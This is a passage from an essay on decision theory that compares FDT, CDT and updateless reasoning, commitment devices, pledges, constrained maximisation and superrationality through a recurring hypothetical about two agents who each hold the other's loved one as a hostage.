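Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better, because the result depends on whom we compare. Among people who have heard that the counterpart was kind, those who exploit get 11 and those who return the kindness get 9. Among everyone who faces a counterpart who predicts with 90 percent accuracy, those who always exploit average 2.0 and those who answer in kind average 8.2. Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life, but he says the engineer's choice still depends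 on who else is around. If somebody punishes followers of FDT and rewards followers of CDT, it would be unwise to build an agent that follows FDT.

In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, who he knows would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. But he already exists and will continue to exist if he stays childless, so a follower of CDT in his place would stay childless and have a better life.

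A defender could answer that this family of FDT followers does well as a whole, since each son exists because of the rule. That is true, but the family can do well as a whole without this man's life going well. Similarly, in the third version of the hostage case, the kind policy does well across two histories but badly in the actual one.

Schwarz would instead build an agent who follows CDT but cares what happens to others. In the hostage case, exploiting the hostage gains you 2 more than being kind, so if you valued the hostage's good treatment for its own sake at more than 2, you would be kind in all three versions, with no need for any prediction. This changes what the agent wants but not how he chooses. It is probably a better way to get decent behaviour in the world as it is, but it leaves open what an agent who didn't care about the hostage would have reason to do.

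The two camps may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributes their persistent disagreement to this, and quotes Paul Christiano, one of the designers of FairBot, who thinks that much of it is semantic and concerns what a word like "right" means. The third version fits this explanation well. Both camps accept that the kind policy is worth 4.5 before the toss and that kindness is worth −1 after it, but they disagree about which figure should guide someone who is alone with the hostage. Using different words for "the best policy to have had" and "the best thing to do now" would remove some of the confusion, but that person would still have to act on one of them.

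### Which starting beliefs count

Anyone who reasons from an earlier standpoint must say how early it is. In the third version, let *h* be the starting probability that you become the holder. With perfect prediction, the kind policy is worth 10(1 − *h*) − *h* and the exploiting policy is worth *h*, so the kind policy is better only if *h* is below 5/6. Just before the toss, *h* is 1/2, so the kind policy is better. If you had learned that the coin was heavily weighted towards tails, *h* might have been 9/10, and you would exploit.

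*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asked where the probability of one half in Nesov's calculation comes from. Nesov's agent first hears of the toss when it is over, so there was no time before Omega revealed the result when he believed that this coin had an even chance of landing heads. He would have believed this if somebody had told him about the game sooner, but it isn't clear why a belief he never had should bind him.

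Starting beliefs can also include possibilities you now know to be false. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a being called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. In the hostage case, suppose there was a chance *p*, before you met your counterpart, that you would meet a contrarian instead. The contrarian takes your loved one and leaves you no hostage. He is kind to her only if he predicts that you would exploit a hostage if you met the ordinary counterpart and lost the toss. The kind policy is worth 4.5(1 − *p*), and the exploiting policy is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, so exploiting is the better policy when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

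You have now lost the toss and hold the hostage, so you know you didn't meet the contrarian. An updateless agent who started with *p* at 30 percent exploits the hostage anyway. Further evidence doesn't change this, because the contrarian rewards what you would do on seeing that evidence. One commenter thought it obviously wrong to rely on an old belief when you have a better one. The usual defence is that a sensible person starts out thinking Omega much more likely than No-mega. That may justify the recommendation to pay, but the recommendation is then only as good as the beliefs one started with.

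The difficulty is worse when the coin is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd, in which case you take the hostage. Before anyone has worked out the digit, you might reasonably give odd and even a probability of one half each, and the kind policy is again worth 4.5. Yet if the digit is odd, it could never have been even, and a faster calculator would have known this from the start. It is unclear whether an updateless agent should act as though he hadn't done the calculation. If he uses his calculations, he can lose to a slower agent who foresees what he will calculate, as happened to the agent fast enough to simulate his counterpart, but ignoring them would mean giving up knowledge he needs for nearly everything else. Dai's formula leaves this question to the mathematical intuition.

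*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) grants that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you only want to do as well as possible according to your starting beliefs. But it argues that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complicated environments, partly because they stay bound by their initial beliefs and partly because they fail to coordinate with each other. The agent who expected contrarians has the first problem, since he is still following the best policy for a world he has long known he isn't in.

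Choosing a complete policy is also very hard. Suppose the counterpart sends you a yes-or-no report every day for five days on whether he has been kind, and after each one you decide whether to treat the hostage well that day. There are 62 possible sequences of one to five reports, and a policy must specify a decision for each, so there are 2^62 policies, more than four quintillion. *UDT1.01* shows that the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game, and that the starting beliefs have to cover how the environment would respond to every policy. It objects that UDT1.1 relies on an enormous amount of information about the world, which its users put into the problem description without explaining where it came from. It suggests that progress requires a narrower class of environments, in which agents could learn from experience what is predicting them and how well.

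In the hostage case, the story supplies this information by specifying the coin and the counterpart's rule and accuracy. A real agent would have had to learn all of this, so his starting point can't be complete ignorance. A natural starting point is the moment just before the toss, when he knows his counterpart well but doesn't yet know who will hold the hostage. But then he has updated on everything he learned before the toss and refuses to update on the toss itself, and nothing in UDT tells him to stop updating at that point.

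## The commitment problem after separation

Just before they part, both agents know they will soon be tempted to exploit each other for a gain of 2 units. Both would rather end up with 9 than with 1, so each would give up almost 8 for a device that bound them both to kindness. Neither wants to bind only himself, because he would then get −1. Once they have parted, neither can make the other keep an agreement.

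Robots could solve this commitment problem. Suppose each ship carries a robot that looks after the captive and that nobody aboard can switch off, and each agent inspects the other's robot before leaving. Even followers of causal decision theory (CDT) would install the robots, provided each would install his only if the other did. Schwarz describes this sort of commitment, which some philosophers call "binding", as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan and no longer decides anything. Everyone agrees that binding would be useful here, but it is harder to say what the agents should do without a robot.

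### How a pledge secures a promise

Rulers once exchanged sons as hostages to seal treaties. Such a hostage is a pledge, something the giver values and will lose if he breaks his word. The economist Thomas Schelling described a more unusual pledge in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a passage quoted in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009). A kidnapper has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, but he's afraid that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail. If he has nothing to confess, he can do something shameful in front of the kidnapper.

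Raub models this as a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust or abuse it. The second player gains more by abusing trust, so the first withholds it and both do worse than they could have. Raub adds an opening move in which the second player may post a pledge, which he loses only if he abuses the first player's trust. The pledge works if he values it more than what he would gain by abusing that trust.

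In the hostage case that gain is 2, and each agent has left behind a loved one whose kind treatment is worth 10 to him. If the two lived in neighbouring towns and heard news of each other every day, these stakes would be enough to sustain kind treatment, because each could promise to treat the other's loved one as the other treated his.

Raub points out that this simple model implausibly implies that people would be willing to pledge things of any value. He fixes this by allowing for bad luck. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a well-treated captive falls ill and the other side mistakes this for cruelty and retaliates. An honest agent who pledges something worth *K* can then expect 9 − 0.1*K*, while a cheat gets 11 − *K*, so *K* has to be more than about 2.2 to keep the agent honest. Without the exchange he would get 1, so he will agree to it only if *K* is less than 80, and a father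 who values his son at more than that would do better not to pledge him.

Experiments suggest that pledges matter to real people, though perhaps not only for the reason in the model. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) tested a model of pledges in the prisoner's dilemma in several experiments. A companion paper, *Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993), reported results that favoured subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan would still be his best choice at every later stage, so that nobody relies on an empty threat. But in a review of this work and later experiments, Raub says that trust and cooperation depend strongly on whether the injured party receives compensation from the pledge. In his simple model that should make no difference, because only the cheat's loss matters.

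### What separation takes away

A pledge can bind its giver, compensate its holder, or signal that the giver is reliable. Separation affects each of these differently.

The pledge no longer binds you, because the counterpart will never find out whether you kept it. He can still mistreat your loved one, but he can't do it in response to your mistreating his, so breaking the pledge doesn't put your loved one at greater risk. The fact that you won't hear about any reprisal matters much less. A father who cares about his daughter would be deterred by harm to her that he would never learn of, as long as he believed his own conduct would cause it.

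You can still recover 1 unit as compensation by exploiting the hostage, but this doesn't help, because you can do it whether or not the counterpart has been kind. The pledge was supposed to overcome the temptation to take that unit.

The signal is the part least affected by the separation, because you receive it beforehand. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase suggests that he doesn't expect a better offer elsewhere, since buying is less of a burden for someone who means to stay. In Raub's model, a pledge works as a signal only when posting it is less of a burden for reliable people than for unreliable ones. Leaving a loved one with you is about equally hard for an honest counterpart and a dishonest one, unless you can already tell them apart and will treat the hostage accordingly. So you learn little from a counterpart's willingness to do it.

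A pledge on your own ship would still work. For example, the counterpart's cousin could stay aboard to watch over the hostage, with the power to destroy something worth more than 2 to you. But that would give you an ordinary causal reason to behave well, and wedrifid's story includes no such guard. Any other solution has to work through your own character.

### Changing yourself before you leave

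Suppose a follower of CDT can rewrite his own motives, and the counterpart will study him tomorrow before leaving. Making himself conditionally kind tonight will cause the counterpart to find a conditionally kind agent tomorrow. Suppose this raises the chance that the counterpart will be kind from 10 percent to 90 percent. That increase is worth 8 to him, more than the 2 he will later give up, so CDT recommends the change, just as it would recommend the robot.

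CDT recommends no such change for the sake of a counterpart who studied him last week and won't look again, because nothing he does tonight can affect what the counterpart saw. If he designs his successor tonight, the successor will therefore honour predictions that depend on what he is like after the change, but not predictions that were already complete. LessWrong users call this successor "Son-of-CDT". If he rewrote himself on a Tuesday, he would be kind to a counterpart who examined him on Wednesday but exploit an equally perceptive one who examined him on Monday.

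In wedrifid's story the agents already know each other, so the counterpart may rely on old impressions. Let *w* be the chance that he assesses you again before leaving, with the same accuracy as before. Rewriting yourself then raises the chance that he will be kind by 0.8*w*. That increase must exceed 0.2 to be worth the 2 units, so *w* must be more than a quarter. If he made up his mind about you years ago, CDT gives you no reason to change.

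### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would adopt a disposition very like conditional kindness. He called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt the constrained maximiser's disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

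This depends on how well people can read each other. Gauthier didn't assume that people are transparent. He called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions by more than guesswork but without certainty. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. When neither recognition nor deception occurs, both players defect. With the hostage payoffs, you can expect:

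- 1 + 8*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q* as a constrained maximiser
- 1 + 10*rq* as a straightforward maximiser

The constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(4*r*)

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other at least one and a half times as often as others fool them for their disposition to be justified. If only one person in ten is, the ratio must be above 3.5. The disposition is therefore harder to justify when fewer people have it.

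Separation doesn't change these figures, since the agents finish assessing each other before it. But MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects that Gauthier's reasoning implies you should drop the disposition once others have acted. Before they assess your character, being a constrained maximiser can cause them to cooperate. After they have acted, it can only make you cooperate to your own disadvantage, so you would then do better as a straightforward maximiser. Nobody has a reason to trust you if you are free to switch, but if you aren't, the disposition makes you cooperate much as a robot would, which doesn't show that cooperating is rational.

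The objection applies even sooner in the hostage case. In an ordinary dilemma, switching early is risky because your partner might notice at any time before he acts. Once all contact is lost, you can switch immediately without that risk, even if your counterpart won't decide for another ten years.

Gauthier could reply that a rational agent adopts whichever disposition does best overall, and that this disposition is one he will never revoke. MacIntosh answers that which disposition does best from now on changes once the agent's disposition can no longer affect the other person. The dispute over updateless decision theory (UDT) is about much the same question, whether a benefit still counts once it can no longer be won.

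### Changing what you want

MacIntosh's own solution is to revise your preferences so that you want to cooperate with people who have suitable preferences themselves. Cooperating with them would then be the best way to get what you want.

Concern for the hostage survives separation better than a bare disposition to treat them well. Suppose you come to value the hostage's good treatment at 3, provided that the counterpart had the same sort of concern when you last saw him. Kindness still leaves you 2 worse off in other ways, but you now come out 1 ahead overall. You also have no reason to change back, because a future in which you stop caring and exploit the hostage looks worse to you now. Someone with only a disposition would be glad to lose it as soon as the counterpart was out of reach.

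Raub also argues that selfish people would change their preferences in such games if they could, and compares this to parents trying to shape what their children want. But preferences are hard to change. Parents spend years trying and often fail, and few adults can make themselves care about a stranger by the next day.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help solve the commitment problem. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody is watching. If other people can see this about him, they will trust him with opportunities they would deny to someone who would feel no guilt. Frank thought they often can, because the outward signs of emotion, such as a blush, are hard to fake.

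Guilt is well suited to the hostage case because the counterpart has to see signs of it only before he leaves, and you can feel it without news from him. If guilt over exploiting the hostage would lower your payoff by more than 2, you will be kind. Living with the hostage may also make you fonder of them, though it could just as easily make you resent them. But this guilt seldom depends on what someone else is doing far away, so a person who feels it may be kind whatever the counterpart does, and a counterpart who cares only about the payoffs would exploit that.

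Other feelings depend more on the counterpart. Raub mentions people who honour trust because they want to return what they see as a kindness, or because they want to be consistent with having posted a pledge. He suggests such motives might work even when the pledge has little or no practical effect. The hostage might then remind you of a promise long after anyone could enforce it.

### Keeping to a plan

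The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could stick to a good plan without changing his preferences or removing his later options. He called this resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan with the best results and carries it out because he adopted it, even when he would otherwise prefer to abandon it. McClennen contrasted him with a "sophisticated" agent, who predicts what he will want later and considers only plans that he will still want to follow.

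Two sophisticated agents in the hostage case both foresee that they will exploit, so neither promises anything, and each gets 1. Two resolute agents who can recognise each other get 9. Unlike the owner of the robot, a resolute agent still makes a decision when he is alone with the hostage. He treats his earlier plan as a reason to act, which a follower of CDT doesn't.

People may not be able to do this at will. In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention. If you have it, you get the money before the time comes to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka thought you would have trouble forming the intention, because you know that tomorrow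 you will have no reason to drink.

The counterpart is in the position of the scanner in Kavka's toxin puzzle. He looks for an intention to be kind to the hostage later, and his decision won't change if you abandon that intention after he has gone. If Kavka is right, an agent who cares only about the payoffs can't form the intention just because it would be useful. An agent who treats having made a plan as a reason to follow it can form the intention, but must already have been that sort of agent.

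A recent proposal tries to make such loyalty more appealing. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (online by July 2026), Schmied describes updateless choice as cooperation with your past self. Schmied uses "commitment theory" to mean the study of which commitments you should make, including commitments to act irrationally later. Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who makes this commitment is meant to act as updateless reasoning recommends, without claiming that their choice changes the past or that each act is rational when they do it.

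Schmied's hardest test is a version of a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a visible bomb, and taking it means burning to death. The right one will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times was to put a bomb in the left box only if it expected you to take the right one. If you had committed beforehand to taking the left box, you would almost certainly have found it empty and avoided the cleaning. If you were willing to accept such a tiny risk of death, you would therefore have made that commitment, and by Schmied's principle you now have to take the left box. Commenters balked at this. One would pay a few hundred dollars out of loyalty to an earlier self, but said "my past self is on his own" if it meant burning to death.

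Sparing the hostage loses you only 2 units, so it is closer to the few hundred dollars. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky made a more relevant objection, that a follower of CDT who makes the great commitment just becomes Son-of-CDT. Schmied replied that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough for the difference to show. That may be true in daily life, but in the hostage case your counterpart already knows you well enough to predict you. If he formed his view of you before you made the commitment, you have no reason under CDT to let it cover him.

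Another commenter argued that the great commitment would make a person updateless only about things he learned after making it. An agent who first hears of the idea when he is alone with the hostage already knows that he is the one holding them, so his commitment comes too late to affect the counterpart and may not apply to his situation. Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as the final word either, and thinks we can't ultimately avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside. One reader of the LessWrong version, whom Schmied addresses as Wei, objected to giving up the word "rational" before anyone has ruled out a theory on which we should simply always do what is rational.

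### When the best policy was a threat

Keeping to an earlier policy can also endanger the hostage, and not only when the counterpart rewards exploitation.

Suppose the counterpart hasn't yet decided whether to take your loved one away, and his own is staying with you. Losing her would cost you 20. He can read your intentions, so bluffing is useless. If you don't intend to retaliate, there is a 50 percent chance that he will take her. If you sincerely intend to harm his loved one in return, the chance falls to 10 percent. Actually harming the hostage would cost you 5 in trouble and remorse. Before he decides, the two policies are worth:

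- threatening: 0.1 × (−20 − 5) = −2.5
- not threatening: 0.5 × (−20) = −10

He takes her anyway, and you and he lose all contact. Harming the hostage now would lower your payoff by 5 and achieve nothing. CDT and evidential decision theory both recommend sparing the hostage. But an updateless agent with these payoffs would harm them, because the best policy was to make the threat and carry it out if he took her anyway.

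Caring about the hostage doesn't necessarily prevent this. If you valued harming them at −50 instead of −5, threatening would still be worth −7, which is better than −10. The threat remains the better policy until that value reaches −80, four times the loss the threat was meant to prevent, because you expect to harm the hostage only one time in ten. A follower of CDT who cares about the hostage even slightly would never carry out the threat.

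Kavka examined this kind of situation in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear war in mind. A country may be able to prevent a catastrophic attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against the attacker's civilians. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people for no good purpose. Kavka concluded that it can still be right to form the intention, which contradicts the usual view that intending a wrong is itself wrong. He also thought that a good and rational person couldn't form it, since such a person would know of conclusive reasons not to act on it, and so might have to corrupt himself to deter the attack.

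MacIntosh notes that nuclear deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma raise similar problems, because in both it is in your interest to commit yourself to an act that is not in your interest to perform. His solution is much less attractive in the hostage case, because you would have to make yourself want to harm the hostage if the counterpart betrayed you, and you would still want to after the separation.

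One reply is that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all whether he opens it or not, to get rid of the witnesses. So he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that his acts under its influence are still irrational. In the same way, it might have been rational to become someone who would harm the hostage, and still be irrational, as well as wrong, to do it.

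This is a good answer to the threat, but it also weakens the case for kindness. If a rational disposition can produce an irrational act, then showing that it was rational to become conditionally kind doesn't show that it is rational to be kind to the hostage now. Accepting the inference from a rational disposition to a rational act only when it spares someone requires a further reason.

Another reply is that people can make it their policy to ignore threats. Schmied describes a blackmailer who will release embarrassing information unless you pay $100. He finds making threats a slight burden, so he makes one only if he predicts that you will pay. If you are committed not to pay, he leaves you alone. Similarly, if the counterpart would be just as likely to take your loved one whatever you intended, your threat would only add to your losses, and the best policy would be not to make one.

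That protects the hostage only if enough counterparts ignore threats. Suppose you can't tell whether yours does. Threatening is worth 0.5 × (−25) = −12.5 against a counterpart who ignores threats and −2.5 against one who doesn't. With the original loss of 5, threatening is the better policy unless more than three-quarters of counterparts ignore it. And if an agent who always carries out his threats meets one who always ignores them, the hostage suffers even though each may have chosen the best policy for the opponents he expected.

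Gauthier eventually gave a reason for treating promises and threats differently. In 1984 he had argued that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is rational to carry it out. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that you should keep a commitment only if keeping it will leave you better off than if you had never made it. A failed threat doesn't meet this condition with the first set of figures, because carrying it out leaves you with −25, and the worst you could have suffered without making it was −20. In the original hostage case, a commitment to kindness meets the condition if the counterpart predicts with 90 percent accuracy, because you can still expect 8 from keeping it, compared with 2 if you had never made it.

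This is probably the best way to keep the benefits of commitment without the cruelty, though it won't persuade a follower of CDT, who sees no reason to accept a loss now for an advantage that is already secure. It also gives up something UDT was designed to provide. In the version where a coin toss decides who holds the only hostage, the agent who loses the toss gets −1 if he keeps to the kind policy and would have had 1 without it, so on Gauthier's later view he should exploit the hostage.

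## Reciprocity without contact as a reason

When asr said he would spare the loved one, he added that his reason wouldn't be an unspoken bargain with the counterpart. Such a bargain would be a form of reciprocity, but people use that word for at least three different reasons to treat someone well.

People are sometimes kind because they expect a response. A shopkeeper gives honest weight so that you will come back. Guala's *Reciprocity* describes two theories of how people sustain this kind of exchange. On the "weak" theory, they cooperate for the long-term benefits and deter free-riders at little loss to themselves. On the "strong" theory, they will also punish free-riders even when doing so leaves them worse off, and even in a game played only once. Both theories require somebody who can respond, and in the hostage case nobody can. If you wanted to punish the counterpart, the only person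 within your reach would be the hostage.

People also feel a duty to return good they have received. If a stranger pulls you out of a river, you owe him something even if you will never need rescuing again. In wedrifid's story you don't know whether you have received anything. But if the counterpart is the only one who accelerates, and he sends proof that he has been kind to your loved one, this duty gives you a reason to be kind in return.

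The argument in the hostage case relies on reciprocity without contact. You are kind because your counterpart's kindness depends on yours, even though you expect no response and owe no debt.

Experiments by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggest that gratitude and reciprocity without contact can lead to different choices. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 97 percent of players defected when they learned that the other player had defected, and 84 percent when they learned that he had cooperated. Only 63 percent defected when they didn't know what he had done. Gratitude might explain why people cooperated more when they knew the other player had cooperated than when they knew he had defected, but not why they cooperated most when they didn't know. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that reciprocity without contact could explain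 this, since your choice is no longer evidence about the other player's once you know what he did. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people use reciprocity without contact much in daily life.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, describes a prisoner's dilemma he ran by post. He asked twenty friends to choose C for cooperate or D for defect, without conferring, and used each answer as that person's move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players got $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

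Hofstadter thought that they should all cooperate. He argued that if reason determines what to do, it gives everyone the same answer, just as two children in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A clever player therefore can't expect equally clever players to cooperate while he defects, so he has to choose between $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects. This holds even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. Hofstadter called people "superrational" if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

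He compared hoping to exploit someone just like you to a problem with concerts. Your friend Jane has exactly your taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same night. You would love to hear her opinion of the one you miss, but she will choose the same concert as you and miss it too. In the hostage case, you get 11 only if the counterpart resists a temptation that you gave in to, which is less likely the more he resembles you.

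Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter complained that some had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. Since so few of Hofstadter's friends found his argument for themselves, it is hard to be confident that a stranger on a spaceship will.

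One defector, Scott Buresh, had felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that the others were like him, accurately predicted six or seven cooperators, and defected because that would pay about three times as much. He treated his inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but not his final decision. Hofstadter thought this was his mistake, while a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would say that he got everything right.

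The comparison with arithmetic supports the claim that perfect reasoners will agree, but not that they will agree to cooperate. If a teacher promised the whole class sweets for answering 49, the right answer would still be 39. Lewis could say that perfect reasoners all take the thousand and all end up poorer. To answer him, Hofstadter has to assume the very point they disagree about, that the right decision, unlike the right answer to a sum, is the one that would be best for all reasoners to reach.

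Fourny (2017) proved that in symmetric games, Hofstadter's superrational play passes two tests that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had proposed for players who believe their choices depend on each other. One test rules out a strategy if its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. Kindness to the hostage passes because its best result is 9 and the worst result of exploiting is 1. The other test requires each player to get at least what he could guarantee himself, which is 1. Mutual exploitation also passes both tests, so they allow kindness but don't require it.

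Superrational players aren't necessarily nice, either. If both agents in the hostage case are kind with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 8*p*, so they should always be kind. But if an agent who exploited a kind counterpart got 30 instead of 11, each could expect 1 + 27*p* − 19*p*², which is highest when *p* is about 0.71. Superrational players would then exploit their hostages 29 percent of the time, because each would expect 10.6 instead of the 9 they would get by always being kind.

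Hofstadter also worried about what he called "reverberant doubt". His friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody does, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If the others decide independently, holding back is worthwhile only when you are at least 89 percent sure that each of them will hold back too. You might notice a slight doubt, realise that the others must have noticed it too, and end up pressing the button. Two agents who are each kind only if they expect the other to be could lose confidence in the same way, and neither would be kind.

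### What would be the case

The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to derive ethics from this kind of reasoning. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), a talk based partly on his book *Good and Real*, he described choosing as working out what would be true if you did one thing or another, then acting on whichever you prefer. He argued that what would be true can include facts your act neither changes nor causes.

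He asked his audience to suppose that the universe is deterministic. Some of the states it could have been in a billion years ago lead by physical law to his right hand being up now. If he wants the actual past state to have been one of those, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't alter the past, but he thinks that keeping it down because the past is fixed would be as foolish as giving up on all choices because the future is fixed.

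A sceptic could reply that "the past was such that I would raise my hand" is just a roundabout way of describing the raised hand, whereas your loved one's welfare is a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Drescher linked the two kinds of fact with Newcomb's predictor, which examines the past state and fills the box accordingly. The hostage case needs something similar to connect your decision to her treatment.

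Drescher's prisoner's dilemma needs no predictor. Two players get $99 each if they both cooperate and $1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, he gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other will find the correct answer. If cooperating is correct, both will do it, so each should cooperate. The payoffs make this easy to accept, because defecting gains only $1 and the other's cooperation is worth $99. Under evidential decision theory, a player who is 51 percent sure that the other will match his choice should cooperate, whereas the hostage payoffs require him to be more than 60 percent sure.

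Drescher extended the argument to people who can't help each other: you may have reason to help one person because your decision parallels someone else's decision to help you. Suppose there are three ships. You hold Bob's loved one, Bob holds Carol's, and Carol holds yours. Bob can do nothing for you, but if all three of you decide the same way, Carol will be kind to your loved one if you are kind to Bob's. Drescher thought this could apply even if you already know that Carol has been kind, which he compared to taking only one box when both are transparent. He noted that this sounds a little like the Golden Rule, though you would still follow it to serve your own goals.

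Clark, in *Good and Real*, a 2006 review of Drescher's book, described the result as an ethics grounded in enlightened self-interest. He did not find the key step intuitive on a first reading, though he allowed that it might be correct. Drescher admitted that he had no precise theory of what would be the case if one acted differently, and that his argument assumes perfectly rational people who know that the others are perfectly rational. The main question for the hostage case is whether a weaker link between ordinary people would be enough. Drescher hoped so, but he called this "an open question".

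### Helping people who can't help you

Oesterheld developed Drescher's extension. If the three ships formed a ring and stayed in contact, ordinary exchange could work, because each agent could copy whatever treatment he had last received. But a single agent who failed to pass the kindness on would end the exchange. Reciprocity without contact needs only a strong enough link between your choice and Carol's, however long the ring is.

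The case is harder if the ships form a long line, where each ship holds the loved one of the agent behind it and nobody holds the loved one of the agent at the front. If the agents don't know their places and all reason alike, each should be kind, because there is almost certainly someone ahead who will do the same. But if they know their places, the agent at the front gains nothing by being kind, so he exploits. The second agent can foresee this and exploits too, and so on down the line. An updateless agent would be kind even at the front, for the same reason he would pay in counterfactual mugging.

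Oesterheld thinks the links between people on Earth usually matter less than the ordinary effects of their actions. But if the universe is large enough, it may contain vast numbers of agents who think as we do and will never meet us. He concludes that we should give some weight to what these agents value, because doing so makes it more likely that they give weight to what we value.

Suppose a thousand distant agents could each do 10 units of good by your values, and your generosity makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to do it. Your expected benefit is 10 units in total. If another thousand agents share your values, your generosity also makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to give up 2 units of their own gains, which reduces your benefit by 2. You still gain overall if being generous loses you 2 units. Large numbers don't help someone who cares only about one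 loved one, though, since only one counterpart holds her.

Oesterheld also noted that pretending to be generous is useless here. In ordinary exchange, you can profit by appearing more generous than you are. But if your reason for kindness is that your counterpart decides as you do, then giving the hostage the least that could pass for kindness suggests that your counterpart is doing the same with your loved one.

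Reciprocity can even involve people who don't exist. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) suggests that you might help someone weaker than you as a trade with the person he would have been if he had the power and you needed help. He would have helped you, so you help him now. This could lead to the rule that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you, and could also explain why people feel more obliged to neighbours than to strangers, since they find it easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour.

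The commenter gjm asked what it means for the positions to be reversed, since a slaveowner in the early nineteenth-century United States could hardly have been his slave's slave without both men being utterly different people. owencb agreed that the idea was underspecified and suggested that any situation in which the slave had power over the owner might be enough. He added that people would trade less when the reversal was harder to imagine. This is a worrying basis for morality, because it gives the powerful the least reason to be kind when their power is most secure. Another commenter objected that nobody can trade with an imaginary person. owencb replied that the other party might really exist elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that pretending to trade might be a useful rule of thumb for cooperating with real people.

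The hostage case avoids both objections, because the counterpart really exists and really has your loved one.

### If everyone acted as you do

Some game theorists have modelled a more Kantian way of reasoning. According to *Universalizing and The We*, a player in standard game theory asks what would happen if he alone changed his behaviour, whereas a Kantian player asks what would happen if everyone changed together. In John Roemer's version, players consider only outcomes in which everyone acts alike. Here that leaves a choice between payoffs of 9 and 1, so they are kind.

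Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow for degrees of this. Their agent gives weight *k* to the payoff he would get if the other player acted as he does, and weight 1 − *k* to his actual payoff. In the hostage case, kindness raises the first, Kantian payoff by 8 and lowers his actual payoff by 2. He is therefore kind if 8*k* is greater than 2(1 − *k*), which means *k* is above 0.2.

This figure equals the threshold for the link between the two choices, but it measures how much the agent cares about what would happen if everyone acted alike, not how closely the counterpart's choice follows his. The Kantian spares the hostage even if he is certain that his own loved one is being mistreated, because he isn't relying on the counterpart to match him. Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours a value of *k* equal to the population's "assortativity", roughly how much more likely people are to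 meet their own kind than they would be by chance. That could explain where this concern comes from, but someone who has it doesn't need to check how alike he and the counterpart are.

*Universalizing and The We* offers a model in which players choose whether to be Kantian. A Kantian player "universalizes," meaning he experiences the result as if the other player had acted as he did. If he exploits a kind partner, he feels something like guilt, which cancels his gain. If he is kind to an exploiter, he feels something like forgiveness, which makes up for his loss. With the hostage payoffs, in the symmetric equilibrium each agent universalizes and is kind 80 percent of the time, and exploits without universalizing the other 20 percent. Each agent's expected material payoff is 7.4.

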